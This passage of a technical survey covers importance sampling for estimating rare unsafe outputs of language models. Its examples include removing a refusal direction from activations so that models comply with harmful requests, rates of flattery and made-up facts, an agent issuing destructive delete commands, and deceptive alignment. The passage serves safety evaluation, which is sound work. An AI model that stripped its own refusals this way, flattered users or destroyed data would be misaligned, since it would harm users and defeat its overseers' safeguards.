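where w_v is the weight that the sample would have under the candidate q_v and w is its weight under the current proposal. As De Boer and colleagues note, this generally requires numerical optimisation, whereas the cross-entropy update often has a formula.

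In the exponential example, the variance is smallest when v solves v² − 21v + 10 = 0, which gives about 20.5. The relative variance there is 26.87, compared with 26.88 at the cross-entropy value of 21. Other comparisons have had similar results. *A Comparison of Cross-Entropy and Variance Minimization Strategies* (Chan, Glynn and Kroese, 2011) examined several problems where both optima could be found exactly. The two criteria gave the same parameters, and the paper suggests that they may be equivalent in the limit of very rare events. *Heavy Tails, Importance Sampling and Cross–Entropy* (Asmussen, Kroese and Rubinstein, 2003) looked at sums of variables that occasionally take extreme values, and found that the cross-entropy parameters came close to the minimum variance.

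Whether the two criteria agree depends on the family. If the family contains the zero-variance proposal, both criteria select it. If no member fits the whole event, they can select very different proposals. Suppose an output has five tokens, each either a or b, and the event consists of aaaaa, which has 90% of the event's probability, and bbbbb, which has the other 10%. Each proposal in the family draws the tokens independently, choosing a with probability θ.

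| Criterion | θ | Chance of hitting the event | Chance of drawing bbbbb | Relative variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.9 | 59% | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Minimum variance | 0.675 | 14% | 1 in 277 | 7.5 |

Cross-entropy sets θ to 0.9 because 90% of the tokens in the event are a. The resulting proposal hits the event four times as often as the other but needs over 130 times as many samples, because the divergence depends only on the logarithm of the factor by which the proposal under-represents bbbbb. Beh and colleagues studied a more extreme case, the normal proposal with infinite variance, but the outputs it under-represented were negligible, whereas bbbbb makes up a tenth of μ.

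*Adaptive importance sampling via minimization of estimators of cross-entropy* (2015) also considers a third criterion, the variance multiplied by the average computation per sample. Some samples take more computation than others, and variance per sample does not reflect this difference. A proposal for a language model that reached the event only through very long outputs would do worse on this criterion than on variance alone.

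### Learning by gradient steps

When the family has no update formula, the evaluator can improve v in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the objective fastest. The directions for the two criteria are almost the same:

cross-entropy: the average of w(x) h(x) ∇ln q_v(x),

variance: the average of w(x)² h(x) ∇ln q_v(x),

with x drawn from q_v. The vector ∇ln q_v(x) points in the direction that makes x more probable, so each event pulls the proposal towards itself. Variance minimisation squares the weight, so an under-represented event pulls much harder when it appears. The price is a noisier direction, because a single large weight can outweigh the rest of the batch.

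*Convergence rates for optimised adaptive importance samplers* (Akyildiz and Míguez, 2020) analyses the variance version. Its samplers minimise the second moment of the weights, which equals 1 plus the chi-square divergence between the target and the proposal. For exponential families, this is a convex function of the natural parameters, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a local minimum. With exact gradients, the mean squared error after t steps, with N samples per step, is bounded by the sum of a term proportional to 1/(tN) and a term proportional to ρ*/N, where ρ* is the smallest second moment in the family. The first term comes from incomplete learning, and the second, which only more samples can reduce, comes from the limits of the family. When the gradients are estimated from samples and the parameters are averaged over the steps, the first term shrinks more slowly, as 1/(√t N).

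An evaluator of rare outputs cannot use these samplers unchanged. Their objective leaves out the verdict h, so it is minimised when the proposal equals the target distribution, which is plain sampling. Akyildiz and Míguez mention that the objective can include the quantity of interest and remain convex if the target's probabilities are known exactly, as they are for the outputs of a language model. The bounds also concern absolute error. For an event, the term ρ*/N is at least 1/N, so with a million samples the bounds cannot guarantee a typical error below 0.001, which is useless for a μ of 10⁻⁶. Once h is in the objective, a batch without events gives a gradient of zero, so the proposal does not change. Gradient methods therefore need rising thresholds or some other source of first events, as the cross-entropy formula does.

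Plain gradient descent on this objective is also unstable. Perello and Akyildiz (2023), in *Adaptively Optimised Adaptive Importance Samplers*, give the example of a normal target and a normal proposal with the same variance and different means. If the variance is 1 and the means are a distance d apart, the second moment is exp(d²). Its slope is about 5 at d = 1 and about 7 × 10¹¹ at d = 5. A step size that suits d = 1 would move the proposal much too far at d = 5, and one small enough for d = 5 would make no visible progress at d = 1. In their two-dimensional experiment, plain gradient descent diverged even though its step size started at 0.0001 and then shrank.

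The remedy is to use AdaGrad or Adam, two optimisers common in machine learning that rescale each step by the size of past gradients. AdaGrad divides the gradient by the square root of the sum of all squared gradients so far, including the current one. Adam uses running averages, which give older gradients less weight. With either, the first step has practically the same length whether the slope is 5 or 7 × 10¹¹. Both converged to the correct mean and covariance in the experiment where plain descent had failed. Adam converged faster than AdaGrad in a further test, but AdaGrad has the stronger theoretical guarantee, because its bound on how much unfinished learning worsens the estimate shrinks to zero as the steps accumulate, and Adam's does not. None of the probabilities estimated in these experiments was below 1%, so they show that rescaling stabilises the learning but not that it works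 for rare events.

### What goes wrong in high dimension

All these examples have only a few parameters. El Masri, Morio and Simatos (2020), in *Improvement of the cross-entropy method in high dimension for failure probability estimation*, show how quickly the standard method breaks down when there are more. They estimate the probability that the sum of n independent standard normal variables is at least 3√n, which is 1.35 × 10⁻³ for every n. The proposal family is all normal distributions in n dimensions, so each proposal has n means and n(n + 1)/2 variances and covariances, or 495 parameters for n = 30 and 5,150 for n = 100. In the test with n = 30, each round had 1,000 samples, of which about 100 passed the threshold.

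Unequal weights make the shortage worse. In high dimensions, one or two samples often carry nearly all the weight, a problem known as weight degeneracy. The weighted mean then lies almost exactly at one sample, and the weighted variance is close to zero. The next proposal is concentrated in a small region around that sample, so it almost never draws samples from the rest of the event.

When El Masri and colleagues gave the sampler the best mean and covariance instead of having it learn them, the estimates were accurate in every dimension they tried. The family was therefore adequate, and the errors came from estimating too many parameters. El Masri and colleagues instead learn the mean as before but learn the variance only along the line from the origin to that mean, leaving it at its original value in every other direction. This takes n + 1 parameters. The line points towards the event,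 and because a normal distribution falls off so steeply, samples that pass a high threshold mostly lie just beyond it, so the variance has to shrink in that direction.

The table shows the average estimate over 100 runs of about 8,000 samples each, with the typical relative error in brackets. The last column shows results for a simpler repair that learns one variance per coordinate and no covariances.

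| Dimension n | Standard method | Variance in one direction | One variance per coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5.8 × 10⁻⁸ (100%) | 1.34 × 10⁻³ (4.6%) | 1.35 × 10⁻³ (5.8%) |
| 100 | no convergence | 1.35 × 10⁻³ (4.4%) | 1.37 × 10⁻³ (7.4%) |
| 300 | no convergence | 1.34 × 10⁻³ (12.6%) | 1.31 × 10⁻³ (27.6%) |

Plain sampling with the same budget would produce about 11 events and have a relative error of 30%. The repaired method is clearly better, even in 300 dimensions. The standard method is far worse in 30 dimensions, where its average estimate is too low by a factor of more than 20,000. Adaptation can therefore make an evaluation less reliable than plain sampling.

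The repair assumes that the event lies in one direction. If it had two equal parts on opposite sides of the origin, their average would be near zero and the direction of the line would be uninformative. Uribe and colleagues instead use the gradient of the score to find the directions along which the smoothed event changes most. They keep just enough of these to bring a bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence below a chosen tolerance, and learn the proposal only in those directions. This can handle several directions at once, but it requires a differentiable score, and El Masri and colleagues point out that the gradient often takes a lot of computation.

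Another approach learns the proposal without importance weights. Kroese and colleagues draw samples approximately from the zero-variance proposal itself, using a Markov chain that starts from one known example of the event and makes many random changes that never leave the event. They then fit the family to these samples by ordinary maximum likelihood. In their test, 80 variables each equal 1 with probability 0.1, and the event is that at least 48 of them equal 1. The true probability is about 8.1 × 10⁻²⁸. A typical estimate from the multilevel method was 3 × 10⁻²⁸ with 50,000 learning samples, while the Markov chain version gave 7.96 × 10⁻²⁸ with 10,000. Chan and Kroese report that their variant of the method does not deteriorate as the dimension grows.

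The multilevel estimate in this test had an estimated relative error of 30%, but the true value was more than five standard errors away. A poorly learned proposal had distorted the error bar as well as the estimate. Kroese and colleagues found that the multilevel method improved considerably with 100,000 learning samples per round instead of 10,000. For optimisation problems, De Boer and colleagues give a rule of thumb of five to ten samples per parameter. The Markov chain also has drawbacks. It needs an event to start from, and El Masri and colleagues warn that it can take many steps to converge in high dimension. If the event has separate parts, a chain that changes one variable at a time may never cross between them.

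## Building a proposal for a language model

The proposals in the previous section had simple formulas, but a proposal for a language model has to choose each token based on all the tokens before it. Another language model can do this, and it also provides the probabilities needed to compute the weights. When the outputs are random, researchers therefore usually alter the tested model until unsafe outputs become common, but when the prompts are random, they alter the distribution of prompts and leave the model unchanged.

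### Steered models

Angell and colleagues alter the model's activations, the vectors of numbers that pass from layer to layer as it processes text. They use a single direction in the space of activations that largely controls whether the model refuses a request. To find it, they run the model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. At each layer and token position they examine, they average the activations for each group and subtract one average from the other to get a candidate direction. They then use 32 more instructions of each kind to choose among the candidates. Removing the right direction should make the model comply with harmful requests and barely affect its answers to harmless ones, while adding it should make the model refuse even harmless requests.

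If h is an activation vector and r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, the steered model replaces h with

h − λ(r·h)r

at every layer and token. Setting λ to 1 removes the whole component of h along r, and a smaller value removes part of it. A higher λ makes harmful outputs more common, but it also moves the token probabilities further from those of the tested model, which disperses the weights. Angell and colleagues often use a value below 1.

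A mixing share α brings the proposal closer to the tested model's distribution. At each step, the next token is drawn from the tested model with probability α and from the steered model with probability 1 − α. Every token that the tested model could produce therefore remains possible, and no single token can multiply the importance weight by more than 1/α. This limit gives little protection over a whole output, because the factors multiply. With α = 0.2, a run of 50 tokens could raise the weight to 5⁵⁰. A defensive mixture, in which 20% of whole outputs are drawn from the tested model, would limit the weight of an entire output to 5.

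The other setting is the switching point, where the tested model takes over writing the output from the steered model. After the switch, p and q are equal, so the remaining tokens do not affect the weight. In the earlier example with token probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, an output of 1,000 tokens had a relative variance of about 23,000. If those errors occurred only in the first 50 tokens, the relative variance would be about 0.65. Switching works well for refusals, because a model's opening words often determine whether it complies. It would be less useful for an event that usually starts late, such as an agent's destructive command after many harmless steps.

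Angell and colleagues choose the three settings with the cross-entropy method. They generate each output used for learning with settings picked at random from a grid. Then, for every point on the grid, they compute the weighted log-likelihood of the harmful outputs, which the method maximises. Each additional point requires one pass over the stored outputs but no newly generated text. They do this for 10% of the queries, use the best settings for all queries, and draw 1,000 fresh samples per query from the resulting proposal. One round of learning is enough because the steered models already produce harmful outputs often, and three settings are far easier to estimate than the thousands of parameters in the high-dimensional problems where the method failed. However, settings that work well on average may work poorly for some queries.

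Angell and colleagues tested the method on the 313 harmful requests and five models from their repeated-sampling experiment, using the 10,000 plain samples per request as the reference. The estimates generally agreed with the references while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴. For every model, the chosen settings gave a lower error than the other steering strengths they tried.

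They also estimated how often two of the models flattered the user or made up facts when asked 20 leading but harmless questions per trait. For these estimates, they built the steering vectors from responses that did and did not show the trait. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer trait.

The reference probabilities are imprecise when they are small. If 10 of 10,000 samples are harmful, the 95% confidence interval for the probability is about 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻³. The smallest possible nonzero reference is 10⁻⁴, from a single harmful output. Angell and colleagues left out requests with a reference of zero, so a request with a true probability of 10⁻⁵ would be excluded about 90% of the time. Otherwise, its reference would be at least ten times too high.

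They nevertheless report much smaller values. For Phi-4, the estimate for a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender is 5 × 10⁻¹². Checking this by plain sampling would take 200 billion outputs to expect one harmful answer. The estimate may be right, but it could also be this small because the proposal produced only very improbable kinds of harmful answer and missed more likely ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate for the same question is zero.

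The high estimates have some independent support. For each of 100 requests, Angell and colleagues took the rewording with the highest estimated probability and drew 100 plain samples from the tested model. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 61% of these rewordings, compared with 11% of the original requests. The other two models showed similar increases.

All these experiments use single answers from models that do not reason before responding. The formula extends to reasoning models if the weight covers the reasoning as well as the answer. But a chain of reasoning can be thousands of tokens long, and every steered token multiplies the weight by another factor.

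Importance sampling with a crude proposal can perform worse than a method without any guarantee. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri used a version of Qwen 3 4B with its refusal direction removed as the proposal, without mixing, switching or tuning. They tried to predict which harmful requests the original model would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts, among requests it had refused 100 times out of 100. Their own method blends the logits of the two models (the scores from which a model computes its token probabilities), measures how often each blend complies, and extrapolates to the original model. It predicted compliance better than importance sampling did, and matched plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer samples.

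The extrapolation assumes that the logarithm of the compliance rate changes linearly with the proportions of the blend. Pernice and Aranguri observed this pattern but warn that it may not hold elsewhere. If it doesn't, taking more samples will not correct the estimate. Their test also measured how well each method separated the two groups of requests, which is easier than estimating the probabilities accurately. The blends could also serve as proposals, since anyone with access to both models can compute the blends' token probabilities.

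### Iterative Unalignment

Steering requires examples to find the direction and harmful outputs to choose the settings. For a very rare event, the evaluator may have neither. Yang and colleagues developed Iterative Unalignment, which requires neither. It changes the model's parameters by gradient steps, using a substitute for the event that provides a signal even if the event never occurs.

This substitute, the surrogate, is a differentiable function of the proposal's token probabilities. Suppose the event is that a certain token v appears anywhere in an output x of L tokens. The surrogate is then the average log probability of v along the output:

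S(x) = (1/L) Σ ln q(v | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where i runs over the L positions. The model gives v some probability at every position, so S is informative for outputs that do not contain v. Taking the logarithm keeps the signal strong. The derivative of ln q(v) with respect to the logit of v is 1 − q(v), which is close to 1 whether v has a probability of 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁹.

The judge still defines the event, so the surrogate doesn't have to match it exactly. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. A surrogate that rewards delete commands would also reward attempts that fail for lack of permission. These attempts waste samples but contribute zero to the estimate. A surrogate that rewards only one way of deleting the data would be worse, because the proposal would undersample the other ways and their outputs would have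 enormous weights.

In a small test of such mismatches, a proposal trained to produce the word "connect" gave the most accurate estimates when the event was only that word appearing. The estimates were less accurate when the event also required other words, or when other words could replace "connect".

Maximising the surrogate alone would produce a model that repeats v endlessly. Iterative Unalignment therefore subtracts a penalty for departing from the tested model:

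R(x) = Σ Σ q(t | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ln( q(t | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) / p(t | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ),

where the sums run over the positions i and over every token t in the vocabulary. Averaged over outputs drawn from the proposal, this equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to p. It is called the reverse divergence because it averages over the proposal, whereas the cross-entropy method averages over the ideal proposal q*.

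The reverse divergence is easier to estimate from a batch than the chi-square divergence, although the chi-square divergence is the one in the variance formula. The largest terms of the chi-square divergence come from outputs that the proposal hardly ever draws, so a typical batch contains none of them and the estimated penalty is far too small. The reverse divergence depends mostly on outputs that the proposal draws often. In a direct comparison, the reverse divergence penalty gave much less dispersed weights than the chi-square penalty. Neither penalty can restore a part of the event that the surrogate misses.

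The penalty also discourages the change that the evaluator wants. It is zero only for the tested model, and for the ideal proposal it averages ln(1/μ), or about 18 at μ = 10⁻⁸. The result depends heavily on β, the strength of the penalty. The proposal collapses onto a few outputs if β is too low and rarely produces the event if β is too high.

Yang and colleagues adjust β during training by means of the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². For ten equal weights this is 10, and if one weight dwarfs the other nine it is close to 1. They divide it by the number of weights, which gives a ratio between 0 and 1, and raise β when the ratio is below a target or lower it when the ratio is above. Until a tenth of the batch hits the event, the ratio covers the whole batch and the target is 0.005. After that it covers only the outputs in the event, and the target is 0.1. (The ratio reflects only the outputs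 in the batch, so it can look healthy when the proposal misses part of the event, a problem that a later section takes up.)

A ratio of 0.1 within the event corresponds to a chi-square divergence of 9. If 30% of the outputs fall in the event, the variance formula gives a relative variance of (0.7 + 9)/0.3, or about 32. Reaching a 10% relative error would take about 3,200 samples, provided the batch represents the whole event.

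The complete procedure is as follows:

1. Draw 128 outputs from the current proposal, which is the tested model at the start.
2. Hold these outputs fixed and take a gradient step that raises the average of S(x) − βR(x). The step changes only a small set of added parameters, known as a low-rank adapter.
3. Compute the importance weights of the 128 outputs and adjust β.
4. After 300 such steps, freeze the proposal, draw a fresh sample from it, and calculate the usual importance sampling estimate.

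Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events with GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). Of these events, 246 are the appearance of a single token, 63 are outputs that a simple classifier rates as profane, and ten are the appearance of three different tokens, either in a given order or in any order.

They chose token events because these have accurate reference values. For each ordinary output from the tested model, they can add up the probability of v at each position until v first appears. The expected value of this sum is exactly μ, and even outputs without v contribute to the estimate. About a million outputs gave a relative error of 1.3% for an event with a probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁹. Counting events would have required trillions of outputs for the same accuracy.

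For each event, Yang and colleagues calculated how many samples a method needs for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability. Plain sampling needs about 3/μ samples because an estimate of zero counts as a failure, and the calculation is the same as for the 3/N limit for zero events. Each row of the table averages ten single-token events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷.

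| Model and output length | Plain samples | Samples after training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 10 tokens | 87 million | 349 |
| GPT-2 Small, 30 tokens | 77 million | 255 |
| GPT-2 Small, 50 tokens | 92.4 million | 1,103 |
| Gemma-2, 10 tokens | 135 million | 1,445 |

Including training, the 50-token estimates took about 37 minutes on one graphics processor, while plain sampling would have taken over 24 days. But with only 128 samples per estimate, the 95th-percentile error was a factor of about 15 for events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷. The main comparisons stop at an error of about a factor of three, so they don't show how well the method would do at the 10% relative error used in earlier examples.

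### When training pays for itself

The sample counts exclude the time needed to train the proposal. Training one takes as long as drawing about 46,000 plain samples on GPT-2 Small and about 54,000 on Gemma-2, so plain sampling would finish first for a fairly common event. The next table shows this for events that require three tokens in a given order within ten tokens of output, again for estimates accurate to within a factor of ten. Values below 1 in the last column mean plain sampling is faster.

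| Required tokens | μ | Plain samples | Samples after training | Computing time saved, including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the, was, and | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 times |
| the, was, people | 1.03 × 10⁻⁴ | 28,999 | 256 | 0.42 times |
| a, the, king | 3.02 × 10⁻⁵ | 99,215 | 256 | 1.44 times |
| the, was, village | 5.75 × 10⁻⁶ | 521,040 | 512 | 7.6 times |
| the, was, connect | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 times |

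Training takes more computing time than it saves at a probability of 10⁻⁴, but saves time overall at 3 × 10⁻⁵. Interpolation puts the break-even point near 4 × 10⁻⁵. The break-even point is similar when the three tokens may come in any order, although the final estimates take more samples because the proposal has to cover every ordering. The rarest of those any-order events, with a probability of 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, required 4,096 samples after training, and computing time fell by a factor of 11.

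The break-even point applies to one event and one prompt, because Yang and colleagues train a new proposal for each event. An evaluator with 313 harmful requests would have to train 313 proposals or find one that works for many requests, as Angell and colleagues did.

The tests also used surrogates that closely fit the events. If the event is the appearance of a particular token, the token's log probability is an obvious choice, but if the event is a response that gives usable help with a crime, the evaluator would have to invent a surrogate and could not easily tell whether it covers every kind of helpful response. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that complex real-world failures remain hard to test because no one has reliable reference probabilities for them.

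### Why the cross-entropy baselines failed

Yang and colleagues also trained proposals with the cross-entropy method, using the surrogate as the score. In the weighted form, each round drew 128 outputs, kept the 15% with the highest scores, and took a gradient step that raised their likelihood in proportion to their importance weights. After 300 rounds, training had barely changed how often the events occurred. A token with a probability of 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ was 1.6 times as common. Two rarer tokens each appeared once in 64,000 fresh samples, too rarely to show a real increase.

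One reason is that an output could score highly without the event occurring. In the exponential example of the previous section, a sample that passed the last threshold had hit the event by definition. Here an output scores highly if the target token was relatively probable along the way, even if the model never chose it. Raising the likelihood of such an output reinforces the tokens it contains and slightly lowers the logit of the missing target token. The target token can become more common only indirectly, if the model produces more contexts where it is probable. Iterative Unalignment uses the same score but differentiates it, so each step raises the probability of the target token directly.

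The importance weights add a further difficulty because they leave little reliable signal in each round. Each round fits an adapter with thousands of parameters or more to about 19 outputs, and a few of these can carry most of the weight. The weights also shrink for outputs that the proposal has already made more common, which slows further change.

Dropping the weights had the opposite result. The proposal concentrated on the high-scoring outputs it had already seen, and its estimates were far too low. Without the weights, nothing keeps an output's probability in proportion to its probability under the target. An output that scores highly in one round becomes more likely in the next, so it tends to appear again and be reinforced again. A flexible model can nearly memorize a handful of outputs this way, then produce them constantly and rarely produce the rest of the event.

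A third form, which did better on short outputs, searched for a single steering vector. In each round, it tried 128 random vectors and moved towards the average of those whose outputs scored highest. This saved substantial computation at some levels of accuracy for 10-token outputs, but gave no measurable advantage over plain sampling at 50 tokens. Optimizing the same kind of vector with gradient steps, the penalty and the adjustment of β worked better, so the vector's limited flexibility does not fully explain the failure at 50 tokens. Changing the parameters worked better still, particularly when the estimates had to be more accurate.

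These failures don't contradict the results of Angell and colleagues, who used the cross-entropy method only to choose three settings in a family of models that already produced harmful outputs. Yang and colleagues used it to find the event and to shape the whole proposal, which is a much harder task.

### Proposals over prompts

The work on language models began with random prompts. Wu and Hilton (2024; published at ICLR 2025) built proposals for the setting described earlier, in which the event is a deterministic model outputting a given token t. ARC sees low-probability estimation as a possible way to reduce worst-case behaviour, including deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims.

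Wu and Hilton's simpler method relies on the independence of the prompt tokens. It gives each position its own new distribution,

qᵢ(x) ∝ pᵢ(x) exp(sᵢ(x)/T),

where sᵢ(x) estimates how much token x at position i raises the logit of t. The estimate comes from the gradient of that logit with respect to the prompt, averaged over sampled prompts. The temperature T controls how far the proposal moves. A very high T leaves the prompts almost unchanged, and a low T concentrates on the tokens with the highest scores.

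The scores depend on which prompts the method averages over, and the best choice of prompts depends on the scores. The method therefore repeatedly draws a batch of prompts, updates the scores and changes the proposal. Each batch also gives an importance sampling estimate, in which each prompt's weight is the product of pᵢ(x)/qᵢ(x) over the positions. The final estimate is the average of these estimates over all batches.

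This proposal cannot represent combinations of tokens. Suppose the model outputs t only after "New York" or "Los Angeles". Raising the probability of all four words at their positions also produces "New Angeles" and "Los York", so with equal probabilities, half of the pairs would not lead the model to output t. The gradient also estimates only the separate effect of each token, while a transformer's output can depend on how tokens interact.

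Wu and Hilton's other method weights whole prompts instead:

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(M(x)/T),

where M(x) is the actual logit of t for prompt x. This allows for interactions, but drawing from it directly would require a sum over every possible prompt. The method uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which moves through the prompts in small random steps. At each step it picks a position, proposes a replacement token that the gradient favours, and accepts or rejects the change with a probability that makes the chain settle into q in the long run. Accepting a change requires only the ratio of two values of q, so the unknown normalising constant cancels.

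The importance weights, however, depend on that constant, so the method must also estimate it. Successive prompts differ by at most one token, so a thousand steps of the chain provide far less information than a thousand independent prompts. If the chain has not yet converged to q, the estimate is biased.

Wu and Hilton compared the methods on eight distributions of prompts, allowing each method 2¹⁶ (about 65,500) calls to the model. Plain sampling would find a token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ in about one of every 15,000 runs of that size. Importance sampling was more accurate than both plain sampling and activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's logits on ordinary prompts and uses it to predict how often the target token would have the highest logit.

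The Metropolis–Hastings method takes a lot of compute because it runs the model forwards and backwards for every candidate prompt, including those it rejects. *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs* (Cao, Betancourt and colleagues, AAAI workshop, 2026) added a quick gradient-based test that discards poor candidates before the full calculation. The test cut the running time on the one-layer model by 16.4% with similar accuracy, and it also saved time on the two- and four-layer models.

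On GPT-2, both versions gave estimates that were far from the reference values and generally too low. Cao and colleagues suspect that, for events with probability near 10⁻⁹, a chain limited to 2¹⁶ calls hardly ever reaches a prompt that triggers the event. Using 16% less compute per step would do little to fix that. Yang and colleagues reached equally rare events on GPT-2 Small, but with a fixed prompt and random outputs, so their success does not show that a trained proposal would solve the problem when the prompt varies.

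### Comparing the constructions

The table sets out what each construction requires and how far researchers have checked it against independent reference values.

| Construction | What is random | Access needed | Rarest verified event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered model | Outputs for a fixed prompt | Model parameters and activations, examples of harmful and harmless text | About 10⁻⁴ |
| Iterative Unalignment | Outputs for a fixed prompt | Model parameters and gradients, a differentiable surrogate | About 10⁻⁹, for single tokens |
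| Proposal over prompts | Prompts for a deterministic model | Logits and gradients, the probability of every prompt | About 10⁻⁹, in models of up to four layers |

The references for the last two rows differ in accuracy, although the rows look equal. Those for single tokens are accurate to about 1%, whereas Wu and Hilton's rarest references are based on about four events each. The steered models have been checked only on much more common events, but those events were harmful answers from models that people use. No experiment so far combines a realistic unsafe event, a modern model and an accurate reference below 10⁻⁴.

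An outside evaluator who can only send prompts and read the replies cannot use any of these methods. Angell and colleagues suggest looking for proposals that need only the output probabilities and the ability to write the start of the model's response, but many commercial services don't offer even that. Another problem with proposals over prompts is that the probabilities of prompts in real traffic are unknown, which a later section covers.

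Each proposal is also specific to a particular event. A model trained to produce one token is of little use for another, and a direction that suppresses refusals may not make an agent more likely to delete files. Liu and colleagues list this as a drawback of learned proposals, along with the resources needed to learn them.

Much of that computation goes into samples that never enter the estimate. Iterative Unalignment generates 38,400 outputs in training and discards them all before drawing the 1,103 it needs, on average, for the 50-token events. Angell and colleagues also estimate from fresh samples only. Wu and Hilton's gradient method instead includes every batch in the estimate, even those drawn while the proposal was still poor.

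## Pooling samples while the proposal changes: what keeps the estimate unbiased

Wu and Hilton could include every batch in their estimate because they weighted each prompt using the proposal that had produced it. Delyon and Portier prove that such an average is unbiased no matter how the evaluator chooses the proposals, as long as the evaluator chooses each one before drawing from it. Several popular ways of pooling samples break this rule, though some of them reduce the error.

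### The martingale argument

Let q_j be the proposal for sample j and let

c_j = p(x_j)h(x_j)/q_j(x_j)

be that sample's contribution. The estimate is the average of c₁, …, c_n. It is unbiased under four conditions:

1. The evaluator settles q_j from the history, before drawing x_j.
2. Whatever the history, q_j gives positive probability to every unsafe output that the target can produce.
3. The weight of x_j uses q_j, the proposal that drew it.
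4. The evaluator fixes n in advance. (A later section deals with stopping rules that depend on the data.)

To prove this, hold the history fixed and average over the next draw:

E(c_j | history) = Σ q_j(x) · p(x)h(x)/q_j(x) = Σ p(x)h(x) = μ.

The history determines which q_j appears in the sum, but q_j cancels, so the sum is μ for every history. Each contribution therefore has expectation μ over all histories, and so does the average of n contributions.

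Delyon and Portier state the result in terms of the accumulated error, the sum of the differences c_j − μ. Given all earlier draws, the expected change in this sum at the next draw is zero, which makes the sum a martingale. The standard example of a martingale is a gambler's winnings in a fair game. The gambler can base each stake on earlier results, but the expected winnings remain zero. Similarly, the choice of proposal affects how large the errors tend to be, but their average stays at zero.

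The samples need not be independent. For two samples i < j, the error of sample i is already fixed when the evaluator draws sample j, and the expected error of sample j is zero whatever the earlier samples were. The product of the two errors therefore averages zero, so the errors are uncorrelated and their variances add. Owen and Zhou (2019), in *The square root rule for adaptive importance sampling*, use the same argument for whole rounds of samples.

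Under these conditions, the evaluator can retrain the proposal with any objective between draws, read the outputs and change the settings by hand, or switch to a different kind of proposal. But the evaluator cannot choose whether to keep a sample after seeing it. If a program discards outputs that reach the length limit and draws replacements, the samples come from the proposal restricted to outputs that finish within the limit. Weights computed from the unrestricted proposal are then wrong.

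The coverage condition is also easy to break by accident. A language model normally gives every token some probability, but many decoding programs exclude the least likely tokens before sampling. If the proposal excludes a token that the tested model can still produce, the estimate omits the unsafe outputs containing that token.

### Two outputs, two draws

A small example shows what happens when the weights do not match the draws. The event consists of two outputs, A and B, each with probability 0.1 under the target, so μ = 0.2. The evaluator draws once from a proposal that gives A and B probability 0.5 each. The evaluator then updates the proposal to give probability 0.9 to the output drawn and 0.1 to the other, and draws once from the updated proposal.

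The first draw has a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The second repeats the first output 90% of the time, with a weight of 0.1/0.9, and produces the other output 10% of the time, with a weight of 0.1/0.1 = 1. Its average contribution is therefore 0.9 × (0.1/0.9) + 0.1 × 1 = 0.2, the same as the first draw's, even though the two draws depend strongly on each other.

Reweighting the first sample by the updated proposal makes the estimate biased and inconsistent, even if the updated proposal is better. The first sample's weight is then 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.111 in every run, which is far too low, because the update raises the probability of whichever output the first draw produced. A larger first round does not fix this, because an estimate that weights samples by a proposal that did not draw them converges to μ only by coincidence.

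A compromise is to compute both samples' weights using the average of the two proposals. The output drawn first has an average probability of (0.5 + 0.9)/2 = 0.7, and the other has 0.3. Their weights are 0.143 and 0.333, respectively, and the estimate averages 0.152.

| Method | Estimate if the output repeats (90%) | Estimate if it changes (10%) | Average | Typical (root mean square) error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
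| Both samples, each weighted by its own proposal | 0.156 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.133 |
| Second sample only, weighted by its own proposal | 0.111 | 1.000 | 0.200 | 0.267 |
| First sample only, weighted by the updated proposal | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.089 |
| Both samples, weighted by the average proposal | 0.143 | 0.238 | 0.152 | 0.056 |

Both biased methods have smaller typical errors than the unbiased ones because they avoid the occasional weight of 1. The example is unfavorable to adaptation because the initial proposal was already ideal and the update made it worse. But an evaluator with few samples can easily make such an update without knowing it.

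### Freezing the proposal and drawing afresh

The simplest safe procedure is to learn a proposal, freeze it, and estimate μ only from new samples. Both Yang et al. and Angell et al. do this. Given the frozen proposal, the new samples are independent draws from one known distribution, so the estimate is unbiased and the usual variance formula applies. The samples from the learning phase don't have to meet these conditions, because the estimate doesn't use them.

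*Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (Aeckerle-Willems, Klebanov and Weissmann, 2026) analyses this scheme with N samples for learning the proposal and n for the estimate. Its bounds separate the sampling error, which shrinks as 1/√n, from a term for the quality of the learned proposal. A poorly learned proposal increases the variance of the ordinary estimator but does not bias it. The paper's explicit rates are for proposals made by smoothing samples of continuous variables, so they do not apply to a fine-tuned language model.

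Freezing the proposal keeps the estimate unbiased only if the evaluator accepts the result. In the example, suppose the evaluator uses only the second sample, dismisses an estimate of 1 as an outlier, draws once more from the frozen proposal and reports the new result, whatever it is. The average estimate falls from 0.2 to 0.9 × 0.111 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.12, because the large weights that look like mistakes are needed to offset the runs that come out too low.

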